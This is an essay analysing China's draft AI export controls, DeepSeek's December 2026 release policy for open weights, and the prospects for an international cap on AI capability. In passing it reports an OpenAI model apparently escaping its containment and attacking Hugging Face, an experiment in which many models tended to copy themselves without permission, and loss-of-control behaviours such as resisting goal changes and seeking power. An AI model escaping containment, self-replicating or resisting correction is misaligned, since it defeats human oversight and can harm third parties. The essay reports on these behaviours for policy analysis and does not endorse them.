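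Beijing would gain less leverage from these controls than it had with TikTok, though. TikTok's algorithm was secret and its American business depended on it. American companies that build on Kimi or Qwen already have the weights, and the draft wouldn't restrict their API access. The controls would therefore barely affect the Chinese technology that Americans use most. That is a better reason to doubt that bargaining was the main motive than the ministry's statement that it isn't targeting any country, since governments usually say that.

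The evidence for concern about loss of control is mostly in the wording of official statements. The spokesperson said the controls would help keep AI "always under human control", the phrase in Xi's July speech, and called for talks with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. But the ministry uses that phrase in a passage about malicious code reaching the wrong people. Its general justification for the controls refers to the risk of "losing control over technologies and their improper proliferation", in the official English of Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The same justification covers solar panels and gene therapy, and it sounds more like a state losing track of its technology than like AI acting beyond human direction. Export licences would also do nothing about an AI system that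 escaped its developers' control within China.

### How do US controls on models compare?

American officials have also tried to control models, and the Chinese drafters could consult their work. In May 2025 a research institute of CCID, a think tank under China's industry ministry, published a Chinese translation of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, hoping Chinese departments would find it useful. The American rule applied to closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, the same figure as in the Chinese draft. The match doesn't prove that anyone copied the figure from the rule, because it was already common in American AI policy.

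The American rule exempted open models completely, whereas the Chinese draft would require an automatic licence for new ones above the thresholds. On paper, Beijing is proposing to restrict open releases more than Washington did, even though it encourages open source. The US formally removed its control on weights in November 2026, a few weeks after China proposed one.

Washington briefly imposed a stricter control in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models, according to a 22 June weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. The bulletin's 6 July issue reported that the department had revoked an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, apparently the same order. Because Anthropic's models are closed, the American order restricted foreigners' use of models whose weights they never receive, which the Chinese draft leaves unrestricted.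 A similar Chinese order would have cut off DeepSeek's and Moonshot's paying customers abroad, and the ministry has taken care to rule that out.

Yuyuan Tantian presents China's approach as fairer because it applies objective technical standards to everyone, while the United States decides who may have AI by country and alliance. This is partly right, since the Diffusion Rule did sort countries into groups. But the Chinese system also favours some countries over others, if more mildly. The Chinese ministry promises extra help for exports among members of WAICO, the organisation China founded in July, when those exports support training, technology sharing or common rules, and no major Western democracy had signed WAICO's founding agreement.

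### Why an export limit is not a capability cap

Under the Chinese draft, a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations faces different requirements if it wants to send the model abroad. People also propose thresholds like this as caps on AI training, but the draft does not forbid a company to train a larger model.

A Chinese company could train a model with 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold, without a licence and with no duty under the catalogue to tell anyone. It could use the model to speed up its own research, sell it to the Chinese armed forces and offer it to customers in 150 countries through an API. If the model turned out to be uncontrollable, the catalogue would not have covered any of the steps that made it so. All of this would remain legal even under a complete ban on exporting weights, and the company might become more ambitious because it would no longer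 be giving its work to competitors.

Enforcing a cap would also require officials to know about large training runs before they finished, which means monitoring data centres and power use, and other countries would want some way to check. The catalogue instead relies on companies to judge their own technology when they export it. It does give officials experience in measuring models by compute, size and capability, which could be useful later, but a cap would require much more.

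The draft is also weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept a cap. We should expect export controls both from a government determined to win a race, which would want to keep its know-how from rivals, and from one worried about dangerous systems, which would want to control who receives them. A draft that removed the easy path for open releases would be better evidence of Beijing's view of open weights, but it would still not show which of these motives Beijing had. The current draft even gives companies a reason to keep their models closed. Under it, Baidu could run Ernie 5.0 in China and sell access worldwide without filing anything, while Moonshot would have to notify the government before publishing a model of the same size.

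## How do Chinese developers decide whether a model is too dangerous to release?

If the October draft takes effect as written, officials will approve most open releases automatically, so developers will still have to decide for themselves which models are too dangerous to publish. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek apparently became the first large Chinese developer to publish its rules for that decision. It released a 12-page summary of its internal policy on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from very capable general-purpose models. DeepSeek writes in the opening that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already have the potential to cause such harm (quoted in 每日经济新闻, *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策*, 2026). It also says it will keep publishing weights.

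### Separate approvals and four areas of risk

DeepSeek offers its models through its website and API and as downloadable weights. Each channel now needs its own approval, so a model cleared for online use may still not qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). The online service's content filters run on DeepSeek's servers and don't come with the weights.

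The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation (such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control. 新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) reports that DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model. This includes models that copy themselves, resist changes to their goals, seek power, or build and improve other AI systems on their own.

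In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek asks the second question because a model that can deceive people but rarely tries to is less dangerous than one that does so readily.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. It compares them separately in each area and ignores overall rankings, because a model that is mediocre on average could still be among the best at attacking computers.

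| Level | The model's ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Complete the usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the red lines, apply safeguards, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Show a documented safety margin below the red line and get the ethics committee's approval |

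A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The analysis estimates how much risk would remain after all safeguards and how far that is from the red line. At L2, DeepSeek has to prioritize safeguards that still work after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data would presumably count, while an online filter would not.

DeepSeek also has to test every model it plans to publish in all four areas with its online filters switched off, because people who download the model will run it without them. Outside tests in October and November suggest this precaution is sensible. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) and Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) both report that the safeguards had improved but still had serious gaps, and Concordia AI found them weaker without the filters.

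### One model, several grades

A hypothetical new DeepSeek model could be weak in biology and chemistry, as persuasive as the best open model, and as good at cyberattacks as the best closed one, while posing little risk of loss of control.

The model's knowledge of biology and chemistry puts it at L1 in that area. If the other areas were also L1, DeepSeek could publish the weights after its usual evaluation. The model's persuasiveness puts it at L2, so DeepSeek would have to analyse the red lines for manipulation and ask the ethics committee for approval. Its cyber ability puts it at L3. Anyone who downloads the model gets all these abilities together, so whether DeepSeek can publish it depends on the cyber grade.

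DeepSeek would then test the unfiltered model and estimate what attackers could do with it. The technology site 智东西 reports that, for each danger, DeepSeek has to record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain those estimates are, how much the model adds to the existing risk, and how much it contributes cumulatively. If the remaining risk were too close to the red line, DeepSeek would not release the weights. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists DeepSeek's options at that point, which include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability. If retraining made the model weaker at cyber tasks than the best open model, its cyber grade would fall to L1 and persuasion would become the obstacle to release. In the meantime, DeepSeek could still sell online access to the original model if it had approved that separately.

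No DeepSeek model is known to have faced these stricter conditions. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813, an August update of V4-Pro, was below the best open and closed models in every area it tested. As I read the levels, the model would be L1 in each of those areas, so the policy would have added little to the ordinary checks.

### How demanding is the standard?

A competitor's release can change a model's level. In a hypothetical case, the best open model scores 50 on a cyber test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek's unpublished model scores 60, which makes it L2. If another company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model becomes L1. DeepSeek no longer has to analyse the red lines or ask the committee, even though its model is as dangerous as before.

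A reasonable defence of this is that an attacker who can already download the model that scores 65 gains little from one that scores 60. Releases at L1 also can't raise the level of ability that is freely available, since by definition something stronger is already out. But a weaker model might still add to the danger if it runs on cheaper hardware or its safeguards are easier to remove. DeepSeek says it won't go ahead with any release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, which should cover L1 too, but it only has to carry out the red-line analysis from L2 upwards. In practice, its caution at L1 therefore depends a good deal on what its least careful competitor has already published.

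The policy also relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3 needed a safety margin. The model trailed the best US model on ExploitBench, which would suggest L2 for cyberattacks, but it led on CyberGym, which would suggest L3.

DeepSeek is not the only developer whose rule lacks numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (real help towards making a biological weapon) identify the right danger but lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently. A made-up number would be little better, and developers could train their models to score just below it. Still, without numbers it is hard for an outsider to say that DeepSeek has broken its own rule.

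Outsiders will also see only part of the reasoning. DeepSeek has to document the safety margin internally but, according to ChinaTechNews, hasn't promised to publish the full analysis. It does promise a model card with each release that lists the risks DeepSeek assessed, summarises the test results (including any from outside testers) and gives its reasons for publishing. Once the weights are out, anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests. That is a better check than the public gets on most closed models, but it comes too late to stop a bad release.

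The hardest problem is that DeepSeek enforces the policy on itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can choose to invite outside experts. Several of those teams want the product to ship, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company. DeepSeek has also promised to keep its evaluators organisationally independent of the people who manage releases. This should make it harder to influence test results, but the committee could still approve a release despite an alarming result. Liu doubts that voluntary promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and DeepSeek has not yet faced such a conflict in public.

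### The Concordia–Shanghai framework and the other developers

For its red lines, DeepSeek refers to categories in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. AI45Lab's project page for versions 1.0 and 1.5 of the framework sorts risks into four domains by the source of the threat. In misuse, for example, the threat comes from malicious outsiders.

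Unlike DeepSeek's levels, the framework's first version did not compare models with their competitors. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as intolerable thresholds, and found that recent models had crossed some yellow lines but no red lines. Crossing a red line would call for suspending deployment, development or both. DeepSeek has combined the two approaches. It compares a model with its competitors to decide whether a red-line analysis is necessary, and only then assesses how dangerous the model is in absolute terms.

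Concordia AI both helps write the standards and tests models against them. It co-wrote the framework, and in November it wrote a separate one for open-weight models with Z.ai. DeepSeek also paid it to test V4 Pro 0813. Concordia says DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings, some of which were unflattering, so there is no particular reason to distrust the test. Still, the field would benefit from more testers, since one organisation fills both roles.

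Three of the eight contributors to the November framework by Tse and colleagues work at Z.ai. The company was willing to delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for safety tests, but the delay doesn't show what result would have stopped the release.

As far as is publicly known, Moonshot and Alibaba have not issued comparable rules for deciding when to withhold weights. Both released the weights of their latest flagships within two weeks of launch, though either may have run thorough tests beforehand. Under DeepSeek's rules, Moonshot's K3 would probably have been rated L2 for cyberattacks because it outscored GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Moonshot would then have needed a red-line analysis and a committee's approval.

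### Compliance, or a change of mind?

Graylin's impression in July 2026 was that Chinese developers gave little priority to loss of control, which suggests that they do little on safety beyond what the authorities require. That would fit their earlier secrecy. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, and experts said companies kept such results to themselves because Beijing was vigilant about AI.

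Parts of the December policy also look like compliance. China's 2023 rules on science and technology ethics require organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up a review committee of at least seven people, the same minimum as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's four risk areas also closely match those listed for assessment in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so some of the pressure may come from the EU. But compliance doesn't guarantee much. A note accompanying the English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national safety standard for generative AI services, questions whether its stricter measures are enforceable when competition in the industry is so "cutthroat".

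The case for a real change during 2026 is that DeepSeek took two steps it had no obvious obligation to take. It commissioned an outside test that it couldn't veto and set conditions for open releases that no known Chinese rule requires. The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026) presents the policy as a sign that China's AI industry increasingly recognises the dangers US developers have long stressed.

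That seems too broad a conclusion to draw from one company. Official thinking was also changing at the time. In September the national standards committee TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a government-guided document separate from the similarly named Concordia–Shanghai framework. It warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that the speed and direction of AI development might escape human prediction and control. It also calls innovation and development the "first priority". A company that only wanted to please officials would also have started talking about loss of control in late 2026, so the timing doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

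The lack of similar policies from other developers is more informative. If DeepSeek had published its policy simply to satisfy Chinese regulators, Moonshot and Alibaba should have needed one too. Something specific to DeepSeek probably mattered, perhaps its leaders' convictions, its fame, or its plan to list on the stock market, where investors may ask about such risks. My guess is that thinking has changed at DeepSeek and Z.ai, at least among safety staff, but that it is too early to say the same of the industry. If one of these developers withheld a strong model despite a substantial business loss, that would be better evidence than another policy document.

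### From limiting releases to limiting development

A developer that won't publish a dangerous model may still be willing to build it. DeepSeek says its policy covers a model's whole life cycle, and the policy includes some measures that apply before release, such as screening training data and protecting unreleased weights from theft. But the remedies the Chinese press lists for unacceptable risk are about what DeepSeek releases, and they don't include a promise to stop training.

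Some developers outside China have gone further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that company frameworks differ on whether they include pausing development or even deleting a model's weights. 刘 reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. These pauses were voluntary, and the companies can end them at any time, but they slowed model development, which DeepSeek's rules on weights do not do.

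In May 2024, Z.ai was one of the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Nobody outside Z.ai knows whether it has ever come close to applying this commitment.

Promises about development matter most for loss of control, because a developer could lose control of a model inside its own data centre before anyone asks a committee whether to release the weights.

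Even a decision to withhold weights may be hard to interpret. A model at L3 would be one of the best in the world in some respect, so DeepSeek could probably charge more for it by keeping it closed. If DeepSeek cited the policy but sold the model through its API, we couldn't tell whether it had withheld the weights for safety or for revenue. It would be much harder to find a commercial reason for neither publishing nor selling the model.

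## Could a country that publishes its models accept a later cap on capability?

DeepSeek's December policy limits which models it publishes, but not how capable a model it may build. A cap would limit only capability, so a government could allow open releases today and still agree to a cap later. It is harder to say how much those releases would have weakened the cap by then.

### The case for compatibility

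Beijing could let its companies publish everything they have now and still agree not to build something far stronger. A cap would apply to future training, and the systems its supporters fear most don't exist yet. The best Chinese open models were also roughly four to seven months behind the leading American ones in the summer of 2026.

The strictest detailed proposal also separates current models from future ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing models. It is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The draft borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts weapons while promising access to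 peaceful nuclear technology. A government could similarly want Qwen used in every factory while opposing the development of superintelligence anywhere. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can count copies of a downloaded model the way inspectors count fuel rods.

In the Asia Society accounts by Graylin and colleagues, Kristy Loke argues that China's commitment to openness implicitly rejects the idea that a few months' lead at the frontier is decisive. If Chinese leaders believe such a lead isn't decisive, they would give up little by accepting a cap. But they might also see little need for one, since people who don't expect a decisive breakthrough have less reason to fear superintelligence.

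### What releases do to different limits

How much damage past releases do depends on what the agreement limits.

| Limit | What it restricts | Effect of weights already in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Operations used in training | Anyone can start from a trained model instead of from nothing |
| Capability threshold | What a new model can do | A threshold below the best published model achieves little |
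| Halt to AI-run AI research | What people use models for | Anyone with enough chips can do the research without a provider's knowledge |

Alibaba probably used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train Qwen3.8-Max. If a compute cap allowed 10²⁶ operations per training run, another developer could download the model and, within the cap, train it further with about five times as much compute as Alibaba used. If the cap also counted the original training, the developer could add only about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, but regulators would have to know which model the developer had started from.

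Z.ai more than doubled its score on ExploitBench in about two months by post-training the same base model. A cap that applied only to training from scratch would not have covered this improvement.

Officials gain little from a capability threshold that forbids companies to build something anyone can already download, so each stronger release raises the lowest threshold worth negotiating. Models can also improve after release. Scher and colleagues note that a new prompting method could make an old model much better at a critical task, and other developers can retrain it. Negotiators would therefore need a safety margin. If the threshold on some test were 50, a model that scored 45 at release might pass 50 within months.

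Researchers at South China University of Technology have a partial remedy, described in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. They train an open model so that it loses its general ability to follow instructions if someone retrains it on harmful examples. The method is meant to prevent misuse and would not obviously stop someone from retraining the model to program better.

Open weights would do the most damage to a halt on AI research done by AI. If only closed models could do this research, a few companies could refuse the work and inspectors could watch those companies. Once a capable enough model is public, inspectors have to watch the chips instead. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously good enough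 for this to matter much. That judgement is now out of date, because by September 2026 China's standards committee was warning that AI had begun to show signs of improving itself.

A shortage of chips would still limit what people could do in secret. Under the MIRI draft, the largest cluster anyone could keep outside monitored sites would be equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That is too little for Kimi K3, which would need about 1,400 gigabytes even if compressed to half a byte per parameter, but enough for GLM-5.3, which takes about 750 gigabytes at a full byte per parameter. A compact and capable open model may therefore be more of a problem for this kind of limit than a huge one.

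### How quickly a compute cap weakens

Published methods also weaken a compute cap, because they reduce the computing that a given level of capability requires. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They placed 179 models on one capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks, and described the relationship like this:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

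*k* is how much capability rises with more computing, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because those models differed in size but shared the same methods. *k* averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

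At that rate, a developer who stays within a cap of 10²⁶ operations can build a much stronger model after two years:

10²⁶ × 6 × 6 = 3.6 × 10²⁷

Training with 10²⁶ operations would then achieve what once took 3.6 × 10²⁷. To keep capability where it was, negotiators would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024.

| Efficiency gain per year | What 10²⁶ operations are worth after two years | Cap needed by then to hold capability still |
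|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 times | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²² |

The table covers a wide range because Ho and colleagues' estimates run from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year. Much of the uncertainty is in *k*. Llama 3.1 alone implies a gain of about twentyfold a year, a result Ho and colleagues distrust. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold a year. Even at that rate, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of nine times as much computing after two years.

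Ho and colleagues also excluded models trained by distillation. Open weights make distillation easier because anyone can download the model and use it to generate training data, without needing an account that the developer could close. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues' data come from years when laboratories could experiment freely, and a strict cap would probably slow the search for better methods.

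*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware performance per dollar also improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 7.8 a year, so a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $1.6 million after two years. More organisations could then afford it, and inspectors would have to monitor much more of the world's computing to catch them.

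Chinese publications are responsible for only part of this. American laboratories also find better methods, and can use them to get more out of a fixed compute budget even if they keep them secret. Publication passes the gain to everyone, including countries outside an agreement. But it also helps enforcement, because inspectors can take account of a published method, while a laboratory with a secret one could go well past the intended level of capability without exceeding the compute limit.

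### How treaty drafts treat open models

People were drafting treaties of this kind before DeepSeek became famous. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, partly modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft from November 2025 is more useful here because it deals with open weights directly.

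Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the figure in China's draft export catalogue. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Under these rules, DeepSeek could not have trained V3. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, and many of them had open weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, but they would prevent large changes by banning further training of any existing model beyond 10²³ operations. That is about half a percent of the estimated operations used in Qwen3.8-Max's original training.

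This stricter limit would be harder to enforce. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s, a cluster just small enough to avoid monitoring, could perform 10²² operations in about a week. At that rate, a group would need two years to break the main limit of 10²⁴ by training a model from scratch, but only roughly ten weeks to break the 10²³ limit on retraining a published one. The draft would let the treaty's technical body tighten the thresholds, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

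The draft's article on training would not stop a company from publishing a new model that stayed within the limits. The treaty's research rules would affect Chinese developers more. Governments, including those of China and the United States, would have to prevent people from publishing prohibited research, which could include methods that drastically reduce the computing needed to build more capable AI. DeepSeek's V3 technical report explains such methods in detail. China could probably sign this treaty and still allow releases of modest models, but its laboratories would have to stop publishing much of what they know about training.

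Beijing might object more to the inspections. Foreign officials would have access to Chinese data centres and the right to refuse a training run. In return, China would get the same rights in the United States and a veto over the treaty's main decisions. Scher and colleagues thought in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept such terms.

### The advantages of coming second

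Chinese officials may be more relaxed about current releases because China is behind the United States. Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans will probably face any extraordinary dangers first, and he infers that officials may feel they have time to react. He adds that watching the American response could let them continue the releases with specific safeguards.

One incident in July 2026 fits this expectation. In the accounts by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo says that an OpenAI model escaped the environment meant to contain it and attacked Hugging Face. Loke adds that defenders used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 after a closed American model refused to help. The danger did appear in the United States first, but Beijing didn't stop the releases. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all published flagship models over the following weeks. Officials may have concluded that the incident was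 not serious enough, or that an open model had helped. Either way, it would take a stronger warning to make Beijing stop the releases.

Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China may also find them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

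A lag of four to seven months may not give officials enough time, though. They would have to learn what had happened in an American laboratory, work out whether Chinese models were close to the same point, and act before the next release. China's export rules took most of 2026 and still appear unfinished, which suggests officials may not act that quickly. Calling the leading developers would be much quicker and might be enough to stop a release, but negotiating a cap with another country would take far longer.

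Waiting also protects a follower only from dangers that the first country survives and can contain. If an American laboratory lost control of a superintelligent system, China's plan to stop six months later would not protect it. A follower that takes this risk seriously should therefore want to restrain the leader as well as itself.

A cap could also help a country that is behind. If both countries stopped at the same level, Chinese developers could catch up to it and American developers could not pull further ahead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. So Washington has a reason to insist on Chinese participation, and Beijing has a competitive reason to agree. But Chinese leaders might suspect that a compute cap was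 another way to keep China behind, especially if American companies had better secret methods.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The official AI dialogue between China and the US last met in May 2024, according to AI Safety in China. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a new dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

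The U.S. and Chinese governments both describe their AI dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither description includes a limit on training or capability. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, uses the White House's term, which makes the dialogue sound more ambitious than it is, because "super intelligence" is only the Trump administration's term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to this usage. The Chinese announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

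Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that US officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said the technology must develop under human control.

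Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but doesn't explain what these are. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but didn't define it. Given how he uses the word, they may only have been talking about AI in general.

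The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two countries had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Both promises limit how armed forces use AI, so a country could keep them while training the most capable model in the world.

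Trump and Xi were further apart on general rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the APEC meeting he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to address security risks together. Xi also asked the other leaders to keep technology development open, according to Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). At least in his speeches, Xi treats openness and control as compatible.

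China and the United States had disagreed about this before. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said AI must stay under human control and urged the major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. AI Safety in China reports that at the same meeting the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI.

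Xi and Ma may have meant what they said, but as long as Washington refuses global rules, China can call for coordination without having to accept any limits. Incident channels are also weak evidence that China would accept a cap, because rivals in an arms race want them too. Scher and colleagues include secure communication channels in the second stage of their path to a treaty, before either country accepts limits, but the two governments could easily stop there.

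Chips remain a source of distrust. Washington tightened its controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new controls would test the improvement in relations. Chinese contacts had told Graylin in July that they were willing to cooperate but doubted the United States would honour an agreement.

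### Do Chinese experts support limits?

Some prominent Chinese researchers have publicly warned about extreme risks from AI. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue, all at Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Scher and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of broad concern about misaligned AI, but co-writing it does not imply support for a ban on superintelligence.

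A later Science article is closer to Chinese policymaking, since its authors include the lead drafters of two proposed versions of a Chinese AI law. Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek are also authors. AI Safety in China reports that they approve of China's light regulation of research and open-source models, but suggest "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks of misuse. They also ask developers for better evidence of safety. The compatibility argument depends on almost exactly this combination of views, although they call for caution rather than a cap. About a year later, DeepSeek published its conditions for releasing weights.

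Some in China's security establishment also worry about losing control of AI. Li Yan, who directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, warned in 2025 that people could lose control of self-learning AI systems. In the same interview, she strongly criticised the United States for treating China's rise as a technology war. Such distrust of Washington could prevent an agreement even if fear of AI grew.

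### Would a proposal about loss of control get a hearing?

Graylin doubts that China would accept a later cap on capability. After talking in July to people close to the regulators, he concluded that proposals based on the risk of losing control of AI were "unlikely to gain traction". He thought China would be more interested in cooperating against people who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

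Talks on misuse, the topic Graylin thinks most promising, might lead to an agreement, but probably not to a cap. Misuse is mainly a reason to restrict who can have a model's weights, so the talks would put pressure on open releases while leaving companies free to build stronger models in-house. A cap might still result if both sides decided that no company should build a model above some level of cyber or biological ability.

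Triolo saw "major evolution" in Chinese thinking about safety over the previous year. He describes a growing network of laboratories, institutes and standards bodies that test advanced models and study catastrophic risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest technical team for testing frontier models, and its researchers have studied whether AI agents will copy themselves without permission. AI Safety in China describes a 2025 experiment in which over half of the 21 models they tested showed a tendency to do so. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could legally demand access to a company's model before release. China has many of the people it would need to enforce a capability threshold, but apparently no organisation yet has the authority to do so.

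Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's forum that China's leaders used to put safety near the bottom of their speeches on AI, but Xi gave it a prominent place twice in July 2026. She calls this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", though she isn't sure whether it is sincere or whether action will follow. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes the earlier speech, on 8 July, as a shift from warning that AI "might go wrong" to saying that it "is going wrong".

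These accounts are partly compatible because Graylin was describing regulators and companies, Triolo mostly researchers, and Lu the top leadership. Xi and a few colleagues would decide whether to accept a cap, while regulators and companies would determine how well China enforced it. The standards committee's September framework and DeepSeek's December policy, which both came later, count somewhat against Graylin's forecast because they treat loss of control as a serious risk. But neither includes a ceiling on capability, so the change may still be too small for China to accept the kind of proposal Graylin had in mind.

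Lu attributes the shift to China's progress. When Chinese models were far behind, leaders could treat the dangers of advanced AI as a distant problem, which is harder now. She also thinks they want foreign governments to see them as responsible. She says they now have more reason to show they share concerns like those in the Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state asked the UN for binding limits.

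If Lu is right, official concern should keep growing as Chinese models improve. But the competitive benefit of a cap to China would shrink, because a country that has nearly caught up gains less from holding the leader back. If a Chinese company took the lead, Beijing would have to give up an advantage to accept a cap, as Washington would today.
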